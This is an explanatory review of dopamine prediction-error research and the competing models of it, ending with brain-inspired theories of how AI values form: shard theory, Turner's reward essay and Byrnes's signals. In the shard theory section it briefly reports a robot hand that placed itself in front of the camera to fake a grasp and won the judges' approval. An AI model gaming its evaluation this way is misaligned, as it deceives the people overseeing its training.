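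The same idea can explain why dopamine neurons behave differently as an animal nears a goal. Suppose the value of a mouse's position rises from 4 to 5 to 6.25 over two steps. The errors, γV(next) − V(now), are then:

| γ per step | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −1 | −1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.625 |

Activity ramps up in a neuron with a high discount factor and down in one with a low discount factor. Masset and colleagues recorded from 90 dopamine neurons in 13 mice as a virtual track carried the mice towards water. Activity ramped up in 53 neurons and down in 32. For the 43 neurons recorded in both the track and the odour tasks on the same day, the discount factors in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.45. Discounting therefore seems to be partly a lasting property of the neuron, although this correlation leaves much of the difference between neurons unexplained.

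A companion study, *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025), examined the timing and size of rewards together in 43 dopamine neurons from six mice. Some odours predicted 4.5 microlitres of water after different delays of up to six seconds. Another predicted one of five amounts after three seconds, with small and large amounts more common than medium ones. As in the earlier studies, the neurons differed in how steeply they discounted delayed rewards and in their reversal points. Sousa, the first author, also describes the experiment in a doctoral thesis, *Signatures and Consequences of Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

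The researchers had to correct for each neuron's discounting to recover the predicted amount of reward from its response to an odour. For example, two neurons with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.7 per second might both predict 5 microlitres in three seconds. Their discounted values would be about 3.6 and 1.7, and dividing each by the neuron's own three-second discount recovers 5. The researchers then decoded a joint map of how likely each reward size was at each time from just 450 milliseconds of activity. Dabney and colleagues had decoded the distribution of reward sizes only from responses to the reward itself, which come too late for an animal to prepare for it.

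On trials when the mice started licking early, the reward time decoded from their neurons was also earlier. Sousa also simulated animals foraging in patches that gave different amounts of food after different delays. An animal with a joint map could switch patches as soon as it became hungrier or ran short of time, by reweighting the outcomes it already predicted. The simulations show how such a map could be useful, but not that mice use one this way.

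Discounting also changed with experience, though the evidence is mixed. The researchers expected neurons to discount more steeply after the longest delay was removed, and less steeply after the shortest was removed. The supplement to the published study reports the expected change for the longest delay (p = 0.04) but no clear change for the shortest (p = 0.3). The sample was also uneven, with 17 of the 43 neurons coming from one mouse. In Neuroscience News' *Dopamine Neurons Map Future Rewards, Not Just Past Ones*, Daniel McNamee, a senior author, says relatively optimistic neurons stayed optimistic even as the neurons adapted.

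### An efficient way to report a reward

The differences between dopamine neurons may have another explanation. In *Reward prediction error neurons implement an efficient code for reward*, Schütt, Kim and Ma (2024) started from a principle that researchers had long applied to vision and hearing: a population of neurons should convey as much information as it can with a limited number of neurons and spikes. They assumed that a neuron's firing follows an S-shaped curve as reward grows, and calculated which set of curves would convey the most information about the rewards an animal usually receives.

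In the best set, the curves are spread over the range of likely rewards, so the neurons have different reversal points, which Schütt and colleagues call thresholds. Neurons with high thresholds can also have a higher maximum firing rate (or gain), because few rewards are large enough to drive them strongly.

This alone can produce the asymmetry that Dabney and colleagues found, without separate learning rates for positive and negative errors. Suppose two neurons fire five times a second at rest, but one can reach 8 spikes a second and the other 30. The first neuron's resting rate is near the top of its curve, which flattens out above it, so it responds weakly to better outcomes and more steeply to worse ones. The second neuron's resting rate is near the bottom of its curve, which steepens above it, so it responds more steeply to better outcomes and looks optimistic.

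Schütt and colleagues tested the theory on 39 of Eshel's 40 neurons. As predicted, neurons with higher thresholds had higher gains (a correlation of 0.64) and shallower curves (−0.55). Without modification, the distributional model explains neither pattern, though it does explain the link between threshold and asymmetry. However, the real curves were shallower than the efficient code predicted.

The theory also explains the results of an earlier experiment in which two monkeys received 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 millilitres of juice. After some cues the three amounts were equally likely, and after others the middle amount came on 11 of 15 trials. The average reward was the same, but 31 of 40 neurons responded more steeply to differences in reward when the middle amount was more common. An efficient code should change in this way, because steep response curves are most useful where most of the rewards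 fall. The model predicted the steeper response in 39 of 40 neurons and a larger average difference than in the data.

Lowet and colleagues cite a preprint of this work as one of two papers that "question the very existence of a probabilistic value code". The published version is less critical of the idea. Schütt and colleagues describe their rule for placing each neuron's curve as very similar to distributional reinforcement learning, and they extend that method with rules for gain and slope. The other paper, Louie's *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* (2022), shows that asymmetric errors can arise from divisive normalisation, a common operation in neural circuits that makes responses level off as reward increases. But Louie also proposes that the brain could use differences in this asymmetry to learn the full distribution of rewards, and later contributed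 to the theory in Sousa's thesis. Both papers offer another explanation for how the differences between neurons arise, but neither argues against distributional learning itself.

Researchers still disagree about what the differences among dopamine neurons are for. If they only make the signal of a reward more precise, the rest of the brain might learn nothing from them except the reward's size. Results from the striatum are evidence against this, because neurons there distinguished certain from variable rewards before any water came, and did so less well without dopamine. Dabney and colleagues proposed testing this more directly by stimulating only the optimistic or only the pessimistic neurons during learning. If the brain learns a distribution of possible rewards from these neurons, the stimulation should change the animal's later willingness to gamble.

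### Several errors about one reward

Distributional learning of this kind cannot work with one shared error. If every predictor received the neutral predictor's error from the first example, that error would be +2 for a drop of 6 and −2 for a drop of 2. An optimistic predictor with learning rates of 0.3 and 0.1 would rise by 0.6 after one drop and fall by 0.2 after the other, so it would rise indefinitely. It settles at 5 only if its error is relative to its own prediction. The brain would therefore have to compute separate errors and return each to the right predictor. Lowet and colleagues suggest that separate loops through D1 and D2 neurons could keep the optimistic and pessimistic errors apart, but anatomists would still have to find those loops.

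The striatal recordings alone don't rule out a single broadcast error. Lowet and colleagues describe an earlier model by Mikhael and Bogacz in which all the neurons share one error. D1 neurons learn from its positive part and D2 neurons from its negative part, and what both learn gradually decays. The difference between the two sets of neurons estimates the average reward, and their sum reflects the spread. This model fitted the effects of switching neurons on and off less well. The dopamine neurons provide stronger evidence against a broadcast, because after the same drop of water some signal a positive error and others a negative one, which a single shared error can't explain.

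A defender of the broadcast claim could reply that the signal belongs to the population as a whole, because a target that received dopamine from enough neurons could combine their signals into one number. In the first table, the three errors average −2, 0 and +2 for drops of 2, 4 and 6, the same errors a standard learner would make. Fibre photometry would show a similar average. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, describes the TD error that Campbell and colleagues found in the nucleus accumbens as support for the standard model. But that finding is also compatible with a mixture of optimistic and pessimistic neurons. If each connection receives dopamine from only a few neurons, as Eshel and colleagues thought possible, different connections would receive different errors, and the average might not reach any of them.

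The results are therefore evidence against the broadcast claim but not against the one-reward claim. Predictions differed between optimistic and pessimistic neurons in these mice, and between patient and impatient ones, but the reward was always a drop of water, so the experiments cannot show whether food and water have separate errors.

The common-currency claim is also unaffected if the animal combines its predictions when it chooses. According to Sousa, distributional programs that play Atari games do this, learning the whole distribution but choosing actions by its average. Lowet and colleagues speculate that the brain does something similar, reducing the predictions in the striatum to a single estimate of value by the time they reach the thalamus.

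## Models that reconcile one reward with many errors, 2018 to 2026

Distributional learning explains why two dopamine neurons can signal opposite errors about the same drop of water, but not why some neurons vary their activity with a mouse's position in a maze or others respond more to juice than to banana. Since 2018, theorists have proposed several models that explain such differences with prediction errors. One model divides the description of the animal's situation among the neurons, and another divides the reward. Others extend prediction errors to events that need not be rewarding, and a rival theory does not use the reward prediction error.

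### One reward, divided by feature

A brain encounters too many situations to store a separate value for each. Most models therefore describe a situation by its features, such as whether a tone is on or how far a mouse has run along a corridor. The value of the situation is a weighted sum of them:

V = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Here f is how strongly a feature is present, and w is the weight the learner has given it. In the standard theory, the brain adds up all the contributions before they reach the dopamine neurons, so every neuron computes the same error. But the pathways from the cortex through the striatum to the midbrain keep much of their spatial order, so a dopamine neuron may receive only some of the contributions. In the feature-specific model, which some of the researchers behind Engelhard's maze recordings first released in 2022, the neuron for feature i computes

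error for feature i = r/N + wᵢ × (γfᵢ(next) − fᵢ(now)),

where N is the number of features. Each neuron receives an equal share of the reward but only its own feature's share of the prediction. Added together, the errors equal the ordinary reward prediction error.

Suppose a rat gets 3 drops of juice after a tone, 1 drop after a light, and 4 drops after both together. After training, the tone has a weight of 3 and the light a weight of 1. Let γ be 1.

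| Event | Tone neuron's error | Light neuron's error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tone comes on alone | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The light comes on alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both were on, and 4 drops arrive | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 |
| Both were on, and no juice arrives | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| 4 drops arrive without warning | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The neurons respond to different cues, but the juice itself affects them equally. After both cues, each neuron's error is 2 higher with juice than without it. Expecting the juice, however, lowers the tone neuron's response by 3 and the light neuron's by only 1.

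Engelhard's neurons showed the same combination, responding to different things in the corridor but much more similarly to the water at the end. A new analysis of the recordings also found that expectation strengthened the water response in some neurons and weakened it in others, by widely varying amounts.

The researchers then trained an artificial neural network on a simplified version of the maze. The network received video of the corridor and learned 64 features over about 130,000 trials. When the researchers split its prediction error by feature, some of the errors varied with position and others with viewing angle or with towers on one side, although nobody had designed the network to represent these things separately.

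The most informative test compared neurons' responses to towers on the leading and trailing sides. Another tower on the left makes the mouse more likely to choose correctly and earn water if the left side leads by three towers to one, but makes the choice harder if the left trails by one to three. A neuron that only detected towers on the left would respond equally in both cases. In the mouse recordings, neurons that responded to towers responded much more strongly when the tower appeared on the side already ahead, so they were signaling something about the prospect of reward as well as the tower.

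Some dopamine signals seem to follow a feature regardless of what it means for reward, which would count against the model. In the dorsomedial striatum, dopamine varies with the direction of a movement, apparently without any adjustment for the reward expected from it. The model also cannot explain why neurons differ in their basic response to reward or punishment, because it gives them all the same share of the reward, r. It best explains differences between neighbouring neurons in the VTA.

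Evidence about the inputs is still indirect. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* (2024) reports visual responses in dopamine neurons that project to the dorsomedial striatum. The model could explain these responses, since this part of the striatum receives input from the visual cortex and responds to images before training. But they could also come from the superior colliculus, a visual area in the midbrain.

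In the feature-specific model, dopamine neurons can differ and still broadcast a common signal to their targets. A single dopamine axon branches through about a cubic millimetre of striatum, where its signal mixes with those of other axons. If the signals mix thoroughly, each target receives the sum in the last column of the table, and the brain learns exactly as a standard TD learner would.

If the error signals stay separate, different targets receive different errors, and whether one cue blocks learning about another should depend on how the neurons are connected. In Steinberg's rats, a sound blocked learning about a flashing light, so the errors for hearing and vision cannot have been entirely separate in that task.

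### Separate predictions for food and water

The reward-bases model divides the reward instead. For each kind of reward i, such as food or water, the brain learns a value Vᵢ from its own prediction error:

errorᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(next) − Vᵢ(now)

When the animal chooses, it multiplies each value by the current need for that reward, m, and adds the results:

V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

This gives the same total as ordinary TD learning until a need changes. Suppose a rat is hungry and thirsty, with both needs at 1. A mixed lever gives it food worth 3 and water worth 5, for a total of 8, and a food lever gives it food worth 4. The rat then drinks its fill from a bowl, and its need for water falls to 0.

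A learner with reward bases values the mixed lever at 3 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 3 and switches to the food lever at once. A learner that stored only the total has to find out by pressing the mixed lever, which now delivers a reward worth 3. With a learning rate of 0.5, its predictions change as follows:

| | Mixed lever, with reward bases | Mixed lever, with a single value | Food lever, for both learners |
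|---|---|---|---|
| Before drinking | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Just after drinking | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| After one press of the mixed lever | 3 | 5.5 | 4 |
| After two presses | 3 | 4.25 | 4 |
| After three presses | 3 | 3.6 | 4 |

The single-value learner switches only after three presses that yield less reward than predicted. When the rat becomes thirsty again, the reward-bases learner returns to the mixed lever immediately. The single-value learner does not, because its stored value for that lever is still 3.6, too low to favor pressing it.

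Rats can revalue a taste as soon as their bodily needs change. *Reward Bases* describes an experiment in which rats learned that one lever signaled sugar water in the mouth and another signaled unpleasantly salty water. Researchers then injected drugs that imitate severe salt deficiency, a state the rats had never experienced. The rats immediately approached the salt lever, although salt had never been rewarding for them. In the model, the weight on salt is negative when the body has too much and positive when it has too little. If the weight changes from −1 to +1, the value of a salt prediction of 4 changes from −4 to +4 without new learning.

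This works only if the rats were already predicting salt as a separate quantity. The model assumes that evolution supplied this prediction, as it might have for water and nutrients. The model could not adjust so quickly to a need for something the brain had not been tracking.

The salt result has other explanations. A rat that remembered which lever led to salt could work out that the lever had become useful. Another method, the successor representation, stores how often each situation leads to every other, so the learner can recalculate value for any new set of rewards. But it needs far more memory than reward bases. In a simulated room of 36 squares with three kinds of object, it stored 36 × 36 = 1,296 numbers, while the reward-bases learner did about as well with 36 × 3 = 108.

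### Dopamine before and after a meal

If the brain keeps separate errors for food and water, some dopamine neurons should be more sensitive to one than to the other. The most direct test comes from the monkey that received juice and banana, but it covers only 19 neurons. All 19 responded more as subjective value rose, and the responses of seven also depended significantly on the type of reward. The researchers shuffled the reward labels 1,000 times and never found as many as seven such neurons. One neuron fired below its baseline rate when a picture predicted the larger piece of banana, although this was the monkey's second-favourite reward.

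However, these neurons were responding to pictures, and a feature-specific neuron might also respond more to one kind of picture than another. A better comparison would use juice and banana delivered without a cue. In the feature-specific model, all the neurons receive the same share of an unexpected reward, whichever kind it is. In the reward bases model, some neurons should respond more to the juice and others more to the banana.

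Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, tested whether need affects the dopamine response to reward. Eight rats pressed one lever for food pellets and another for sugar solution while the researchers measured dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens. Before some sessions, the rats had unlimited access to one reward for an hour, after which they preferred the other. An unexpected pellet raised dopamine in rats that had filled up on sugar solution, but not in rats that had filled up on pellets.

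A single-value learner could also produce that result, because a pellet is worth less to a rat that has just eaten. Researchers can distinguish the models only on the first trial, before the rat has tasted either reward in its new state. A single-value learner should respond to both cues as before, whereas a reward-bases learner should respond less to the cue for the unwanted reward.

On the first trial, dopamine responses to both cues were smaller than in an earlier session, and the reduction was no greater for the unwanted reward. A few seconds later, after the lever had come out but before the reward arrived, dopamine was lower for the unwanted reward. *Reward Bases* fits its model to this later period. The initial drop in the cue responses looks more like an effect of a general loss of appetite, although it became selective within the first part of the session. When the rats were hungry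 again at their next session, the cue responses immediately returned to normal, as if the rats had kept what they learned when hungry.

In a later experiment with 14 rats, dopamine responses to a food cue also fell promptly after a meal, without any new pairings of cue and food (*Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release Are Governed by Both Model-Based and Model-Free Mechanisms*, 2024). This is further evidence against a fixed stored value. But the cue predicted only food, so the experiment cannot show whether the change was specific to food.

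Once swallowed, food and water seem to affect different dopamine neurons. Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, imaged neurons in the VTA of thirsty mice. Many responded while the mice drank, and 39% became active in a second wave about ten minutes after drinking began, as the water entered the blood. Other neurons responded to liquid food in the gut. How strongly a neuron responded to water did not predict how strongly it responded to nutrients. Mice could learn to prefer one fluid over another purely because it rehydrated them better, but not if the researchers silenced their VTA dopamine neurons after they drank.

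These signals could train separate predictions for food and water. But they last for many minutes, and Grove and colleagues did not show that they shrink when the mouse expects the water, as a prediction error should.

Responses to external cues overlap much more. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (2025), Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues taught mice that one tone meant food and another meant water. In hungry mice, 72% of 84 VTA dopamine neurons responded to both tones, and in thirsty mice, 62% of 69 did. Neurons that responded strongly to one tone also tended to respond strongly to the other. Hunger increased only the responses to the food tone. Stimulating hunger-producing neurons in the hypothalamus of mice that had eaten also increased only those responses, and made them even larger than in hungry mice.

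These findings support the weighting by need but count against a version of the model in which each dopamine neuron handles only one kind of reward. *Reward Bases* also describes a version in which neurons carry mixtures. Suppose the food error is +1 and the water error is −1. A neuron that mixes them in proportions of 0.8 and 0.2 sends 0.6, and one with the opposite proportions sends −0.6. The two signals together still distinguish the two errors. In a simulation with random mixtures and random connections to the striatum, the network learned the correct values for juice and banana.

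If every neuron mixed the errors equally, the errors would cancel to 0 in all of them, and neither prediction would improve. Mamaligas and colleagues found responses that were correlated but not identical, so neurons may still mix the errors differently enough to improve both predictions. Recording the same neurons while food and water change unexpectedly and independently would show whether the mixtures differ enough.

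### Predictions about events that are not rewards

Neither model explains why dopamine neurons respond when one neutral cue unexpectedly follows another. In 2018, theorists extended the successor representation to cover such cases. In their theory, the brain predicts how much of each feature j, such as a click or the taste of grape, will occur in the future. The prediction is Mⱼ, and it has its own TD error:

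errorⱼ = fⱼ(now) + γMⱼ(next) − Mⱼ(now)

The learner finds the value of a situation by multiplying the prediction for each feature by the reward attached to that feature and adding the results. If the amount of reward is one of the features, its error is the ordinary reward prediction error, so the standard theory is a special case.

If a rat expects a drop of grape drink and receives punch of equal value, the error for punch is +1, the error for grape is −1 and the error for reward is 0. The unweighted sum is zero, but real dopamine neurons increased their firing after changes of flavour. The theory's simulations therefore shrink negative errors to a quarter of their size, since dopamine neurons can reduce their firing only a little. The total is then 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Without an asymmetry like this, the response would have to appear in the pattern of firing across neurons.

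The theory explains how a rat can learn that a tone precedes a click without any reward, and why an artificial burst of dopamine can strengthen that learning. It less easily explains why illness after eating pellets reduced the rats' response to cue C. The rats had learned that C led to cue X before they learned that X led to pellets, so their stored prediction for C could not have included pellets. Letting the artificial burst strengthen predictions of every feature, including food, could reproduce the result, but the rats would then have searched for food during the neutral cues from the start, and they did not. The theorists therefore turned to a form of mental rehearsal, in which the simulated animal revisits X while the food is being paired with illness. They point out that the effect should then be weaker if the test comes soon after the pairing, because the animal has little time to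 rehearse.

Researchers can also test the theory by leaving out an expected neutral event. If an animal expects a click and hears nothing, the error for the click is −1, and the pattern of dopamine activity should change. Recordings by Costa and colleagues make the theory more plausible, because the researchers could separate errors about neutral cues from the cues' novelty and intensity.

In *Dopaminergic prediction errors in the ventral tegmental area reflect a multithreaded predictive model*, Takahashi, Stalnaker and colleagues (2023) stay closer to reward. They asked what a rat expects after a reward arrives early. When a rat entered a well, it received chocolate or vanilla milk after either half a second or three seconds, and always received water at five seconds. The rats liked both flavours equally. Occasionally, milk that had been arriving at three seconds began to arrive at half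 a second, in either the same flavour or the other one.

The 120 neurons in the analysis fired more when the milk came early. They paused at three seconds, when the milk had previously been due, only if the flavour had changed, as though milk of the original flavour were still missing. After a flavour change, the rats also licked more at that moment. The later drop of water produced only a small response whether or not the flavour had changed, so the early milk had not cancelled the rats' expectation of water.

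A TD learner with a single stream of predictions cannot reproduce this pattern. If the early milk leaves the stream running, the learner should register a missing reward at three seconds whatever the flavour. If the milk resets the stream, the learner no longer expects the water and should be surprised by it every time. The multithreaded model gives chocolate, vanilla and water their own streams. With a reward of 1 and no discounting, the errors for a rat that expects chocolate at three seconds are:

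| What arrives at half a second | Error at half a second | Error at three seconds | Error when water arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Vanilla | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The chocolate ends the chocolate stream, and the vanilla looks like an extra reward. In the recordings, the pause after a change of flavour was clear only on the first trial. Takahashi and colleagues take this to mean the streams are only partly separate.

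Every error in this model can still be about reward, so the model is compatible with the one-reward claim. The neurons could even broadcast the total of the errors from all the streams. But if vanilla arrived exactly when chocolate was due, the total would be +1 − 1 = 0, and neither prediction would be corrected. To learn from the swap, the brain would need to keep the two errors separate.

### Learning backwards from a reward

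All these models predict forwards, from a cue to what will follow. In 2022, Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, proposed that animals mainly learn backwards, by checking what came before an important event. In this theory, called ANCCR ("adjusted net contingency of causal relations"), dopamine marks an event as important enough to learn about its causes, rather than carrying a reward prediction error.

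The two directions can give very different answers. Suppose a tone sounds 100 times and only 10 of the tones lead to food, but food never comes without the tone. Looking forwards, a tone leads to food 10% of the time. Looking backwards, the tone preceded the food 100% of the time. An animal that has stored the backward figure can recover the forward one with Bayes' rule:

P(food follows tone) = P(tone preceded food) × P(food) / P(tone)

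Food is a tenth as common as the tone, so the result is 100% × 0.1 = 10%.

In 2025, Qian, Burrell and colleagues argued that a reward prediction error over inferred states can account for the data behind the retrospective theory. The idea is that an animal may not know which situation it is in and may have to infer it. Suppose a mouse has learned that a tone is worth 1 in a "training" situation and 0 in an "extinction" situation, in which the tone no longer brings reward. If the mouse thinks there is a 10% chance it is in training, the tone is worth 0.1. One unexpected reward could raise that chance to 80% and the tone's value to 0.8. The mouse would seem to relearn almost at once, although neither stored value had changed.

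Namboodiri's laboratory has since looked for experiments in which inferred situations and backward learning would give different results. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) taught mice that each of two tones, A and B, led to sugar water half the time. They then stopped rewarding A. During this phase, one group heard only A, while another also heard B, which was still rewarded. Next, both tones went unrewarded for a while before the original rewards returned.

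Mice that had heard A alone started licking to it again within a few trials. Those that had also received rewards after B relearned A as slowly as they had learned it the first time, and 40% never relearned it. In backward learning, the memory of A can change only when a reward arrives. If a mouse updates its backward estimate for A by a tenth each time, twenty rewards without A reduce the estimate from 50% to about 6%, while twenty presentations of A without reward leave it at 50%.

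When the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons during the rewards after B, the mice kept their memory of A and relearned it quickly. This fits the idea that dopamine lets a reward change what the animal remembers about earlier cues.

One existing model, in which animals infer what situation they are in, could explain the difference between the two original groups. If B still brings reward, the mouse may believe it is still in the training situation, and so overwrite the value it stored for A there. Jeong and colleagues therefore played A without reward to another group for five days, and only then gave them sessions with B and sugar water. Under this model, the mice should by then have assigned the unrewarded tones to a new situation, leaving the old value of A intact. But they too were slow to relearn A. Rewards that came without any tone slowed relearning of both A and B.

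This is strong evidence against the inferred-situation models the researchers tested, but weaker evidence against prediction errors in general. A prediction-error model could allow a reward after B to lower the value of A even though A is absent, and some older theories of conditioning have such rules. However, such a model would be much closer to backward learning.

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reports another problem for standard TD learning. Thirsty mice heard a brief tone followed by sugar water, with either 60 or 600 seconds between trials. Mice with the short gaps needed 94 pairings on average before they licked in response to the tone, and mice with the long gaps needed 8.8. The two numbers would be the same if each pairing taught the mice a fixed amount. Because the short-gap group had about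 50 pairings an hour and the long-gap group had about six, both groups took between one and a half and two hours to learn. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 pairings in the short-gap group and 3.6 in the long-gap group. A comparison of 30-second and 300-second gaps gave a similar ratio. In an experiment with shocks, tripling the time between shocks cut the number of pairings needed to a third.

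The retrospective theory explains this with a learning rate that rises in proportion to the time between rewards. TD learning does not fix its learning rate, α, so a theorist could make α depend on that time too, and then the result would not distinguish forward from backward learning. But this rule would have to be added to TD learning, which does not predict it. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events and is reflected in the dopamine response to cues* (2024) offers another alternative based on time instead of trials, which compares the rate of reward while a cue is on with the rate over the whole session.

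### Extending the prediction error or replacing it

Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, argue that a modified prediction error can account for three findings often raised as objections to the standard theory: dopamine ramps up as an animal approaches a reward, responds to sensations and movements, and influences which action the animal takes. They say that some other findings seem to require fundamentally different theories. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) expect the temporal-difference (TD) framework to be either "significantly improved or abandoned altogether".

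Much of the disagreement is about how freely theorists may choose the situations and features from which an animal predicts. With the right set, a model can explain many results after the fact. The results involving the towers in Engelhard's maze and the early milk are more convincing because they tie the choice to something researchers can vary. The experiment that separated the unrewarded tone from the later rewards is also more convincing, and its result went against the prediction-error models.

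The table compares the models with the claims that dopamine broadcasts one number and that all prediction errors are about the same reward.

| Model | Broadcast claim | One-reward claim | What would count against the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-specific errors | False for single neurons, but can hold for targets that add up their signals | Holds | Neurons that follow a feature regardless of what it means for reward |
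| Reward bases | False | False | Every neuron mixing food and water errors in the same proportions |
| Errors about all features (successor representation) | False | False | No change in dopamine activity when an expected neutral event is missing |
| Multithreaded predictions | Can hold for the total, but learning from a swap of flavours needs separate errors | Can hold | Early milk of a new flavour cancelling the expectation of the old one |
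| Reward prediction error over inferred situations | Can hold | Holds | Later rewards erasing a memory that extinction had left intact |
| Retrospective learning | Can hold for a signal that marks important events | Does not apply, because dopamine carries no reward prediction error | Unrewarded cues erasing the memory without any rewards |

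## Theories of how values form in AI that draw on the brain, 2021 to 2026

Developers train many AI systems with reinforcement learning, so some AI safety researchers look to the brain for clues about what such training produces. People also learn from reward, and they come to care about things such as friendship and fairness. Understanding how this happens might let researchers predict or shape the values an AI system learns. Their theories differ on how many teaching signals the brain uses and how much the details of those signals matter.

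### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published shard theory in 2022. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, summarises it. Learned values are influences on decisions that past reinforcement created and that become active only in certain contexts. Pope and Turner call these influences shards. For example, a person's reward circuitry responds when a friend smiles, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. The podcast AXRP (2023), in an interview with Pope, described the theory as a view of AI alignment that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to.)

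Pope and Turner make three assumptions about the brain. The first is that the cortex starts out with largely random local connections, so it holds no ready-made goals. The second is that the cortex builds a model of the world by predicting its sensory input and correcting its mistakes. The third is that innate circuits deeper in the brain supply reward, which strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it. These circuits are crude and might respond to sugar, for example, without containing any concept of juice.

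Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, compares the cortex to an artificial neural network in training, with the outside world supplying observations and innate circuitry supplying reinforcement. A person's learned values should then depend on both, and Udell would analyse any trained neural network the same way.

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby with a pouch of juice. The baby's innate circuitry responds to sugar, so the first sip, perhaps accidental, produces reward. The reward strengthens whatever the brain was doing just before, including directing the baby to reach for a pouch it could see. The baby is then more likely to reach for a pouch the next time it sees one, but this learned tendency stays inactive when no pouch is in sight.

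Meanwhile, the baby's model of the world improves, and the baby learns that a pouch is still there after it looks away. If it turns round, finds the pouch and drinks, the reward strengthens turning round as well. Later, the baby can work out that there is probably juice in the kitchen, and reward strengthens plans that use this knowledge. Without needing to know anything about reward, the baby now has a juice shard, which favours any plan that leads to juice in its model of the world.

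### Turner's claim about reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner drew the broader conclusion that AI systems trained by deep reinforcement learning, which uses reward to train neural networks, will not come to care mainly about reward itself. Turner also argued that reward changes the network and does not express how good an outcome is, as a utility function would. If a robot receives reward for picking up rubbish, training strengthens the parts of its network that it uses to recognise rubbish, look for it and put it away.

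A simplified learning rule shows why this might happen:

change in strength = learning rate × reward × activity before the reward.

With a learning rate of 0.5 and a reward of 1, the robot's network might change as follows:

| What the network was computing | Activity | Change in strength |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an object is rubbish | 1 | 0.5 |
| How to reach the object | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| How to get more reward | 0 | 0 |

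Reward appears in the learning rule only as a multiplier that strengthens whatever was active. If the robot had no active representation of reward, training cannot strengthen one.

Critics reply that a more capable system will sometimes think about reward. If the last row had an activity of 1, its strength would rise by 0.5 too. Working out what earns reward is useful in every task, whereas looking for rubbish helps only where there is rubbish. Long training on varied tasks could therefore favour the general strategy. Turner has since limited the essay's claim to a family of algorithms that adjust a system's choices directly, without planning from a model of the world. The rule supports a modest version of the claim, that a trained system need not aim at reward. Whether a particular system does depends on what it was computing when the reward came.

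Shard theorists are fairly hopeful about AI, because developers decide what to reinforce and when. Turner has sketched how developers might train a system to make diamonds. They would first make sure that its world model included the concept of a diamond, then use training situations that encourage a diamond shard to grow. But reward can strengthen the wrong thing. In one well-known case, a robot hand learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it seemed to have grasped an object, and the people judging it approved, which reinforced the trick.

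### Does shard theory need a single reward signal?

Shard theory's three assumptions don't require a single reward signal. A single signal could produce many shards, because juice in the kitchen and a friend's smile in the playground reinforce different thoughts. Several signals could also do so, but those shards would differ in what could change them.

Suppose a child walks past a barking dog every afternoon to fetch juice from a cupboard. If the child's brain has separate errors for reward, threat and action, as the recordings from mice suggest, each error could teach a different part of this behaviour:

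| What happens | Attraction to the cupboard | Wariness of the dog | Habit of taking that route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cupboard is empty from now on | Fades | No direct effect | Grows with each trip |
| The dog never does any harm | No direct effect | Fades slowly | Grows with each trip |
| The child starts to take another route | No direct effect | No direct effect | May remain, alongside a new habit |

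With one broadcast reward error, a child's disappointment at finding the cupboard empty would weaken both the attraction to juice and the habit of going to the cupboard. With separate errors, the habit could continue after the juice was gone. Shard theory would then have to widen its idea of reinforcement, because repetition alone would have created one of the child's shards. Developers would also have less control over an AI system that learned from separate errors, because ending the reward for an unwanted behaviour would weaken only the influences that reward had taught.

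### Byrnes's three kinds of dopamine signal

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, had already argued for several signals in *Big picture of phasic dopamine* (2021). He compared them to the ways a teacher can mark a test, by giving only an overall grade, grading each page, or correcting individual answers.

The overall grade corresponds to the main reward. The hypothalamus and brainstem, two old structures at the base of the brain, would compute it from pain, taste, hunger and probably hundreds of other inputs. Parts of the brain that weigh very different goods against each other, such as staying dry and finding food, would learn from errors in predicting this reward.

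Local rewards, like grades for each page, judge only what one circuit does. Byrnes illustrates their advantage with the spaceship in *Star Wars*, where Chewbacca flies while Han Solo fires the guns. Suppose the flying is 3 points better than expected and the shooting is 1 point worse. If both learn from the total, the error is +2, and Solo learns to repeat his bad shots. With separate errors of +3 and −1, Chewbacca learns to repeat what he did and Solo learns to change what he did. Solo would eventually learn from the shared error too, because Chewbacca's good and bad days would average out, but it would take longer.

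Byrnes's best example of a local reward is birdsong. Fewer than 15% of the dopamine neurons in a songbird's ventral tegmental area project to the vocal motor system. These neurons signalled errors in the song, while most of those projecting to other motor areas did not.

In supervised learning, the learner gets corrected answers that show what it should have done. If a ball hits someone in the head, innate circuitry can signal that flinching a moment earlier would have been right, and a circuit that controls flinching can learn from that signal. Byrnes proposed dozens of these signals, for reactions such as freezing, sweating and laughing, but had not found particularly good evidence that each reaction has its own dopamine signal.

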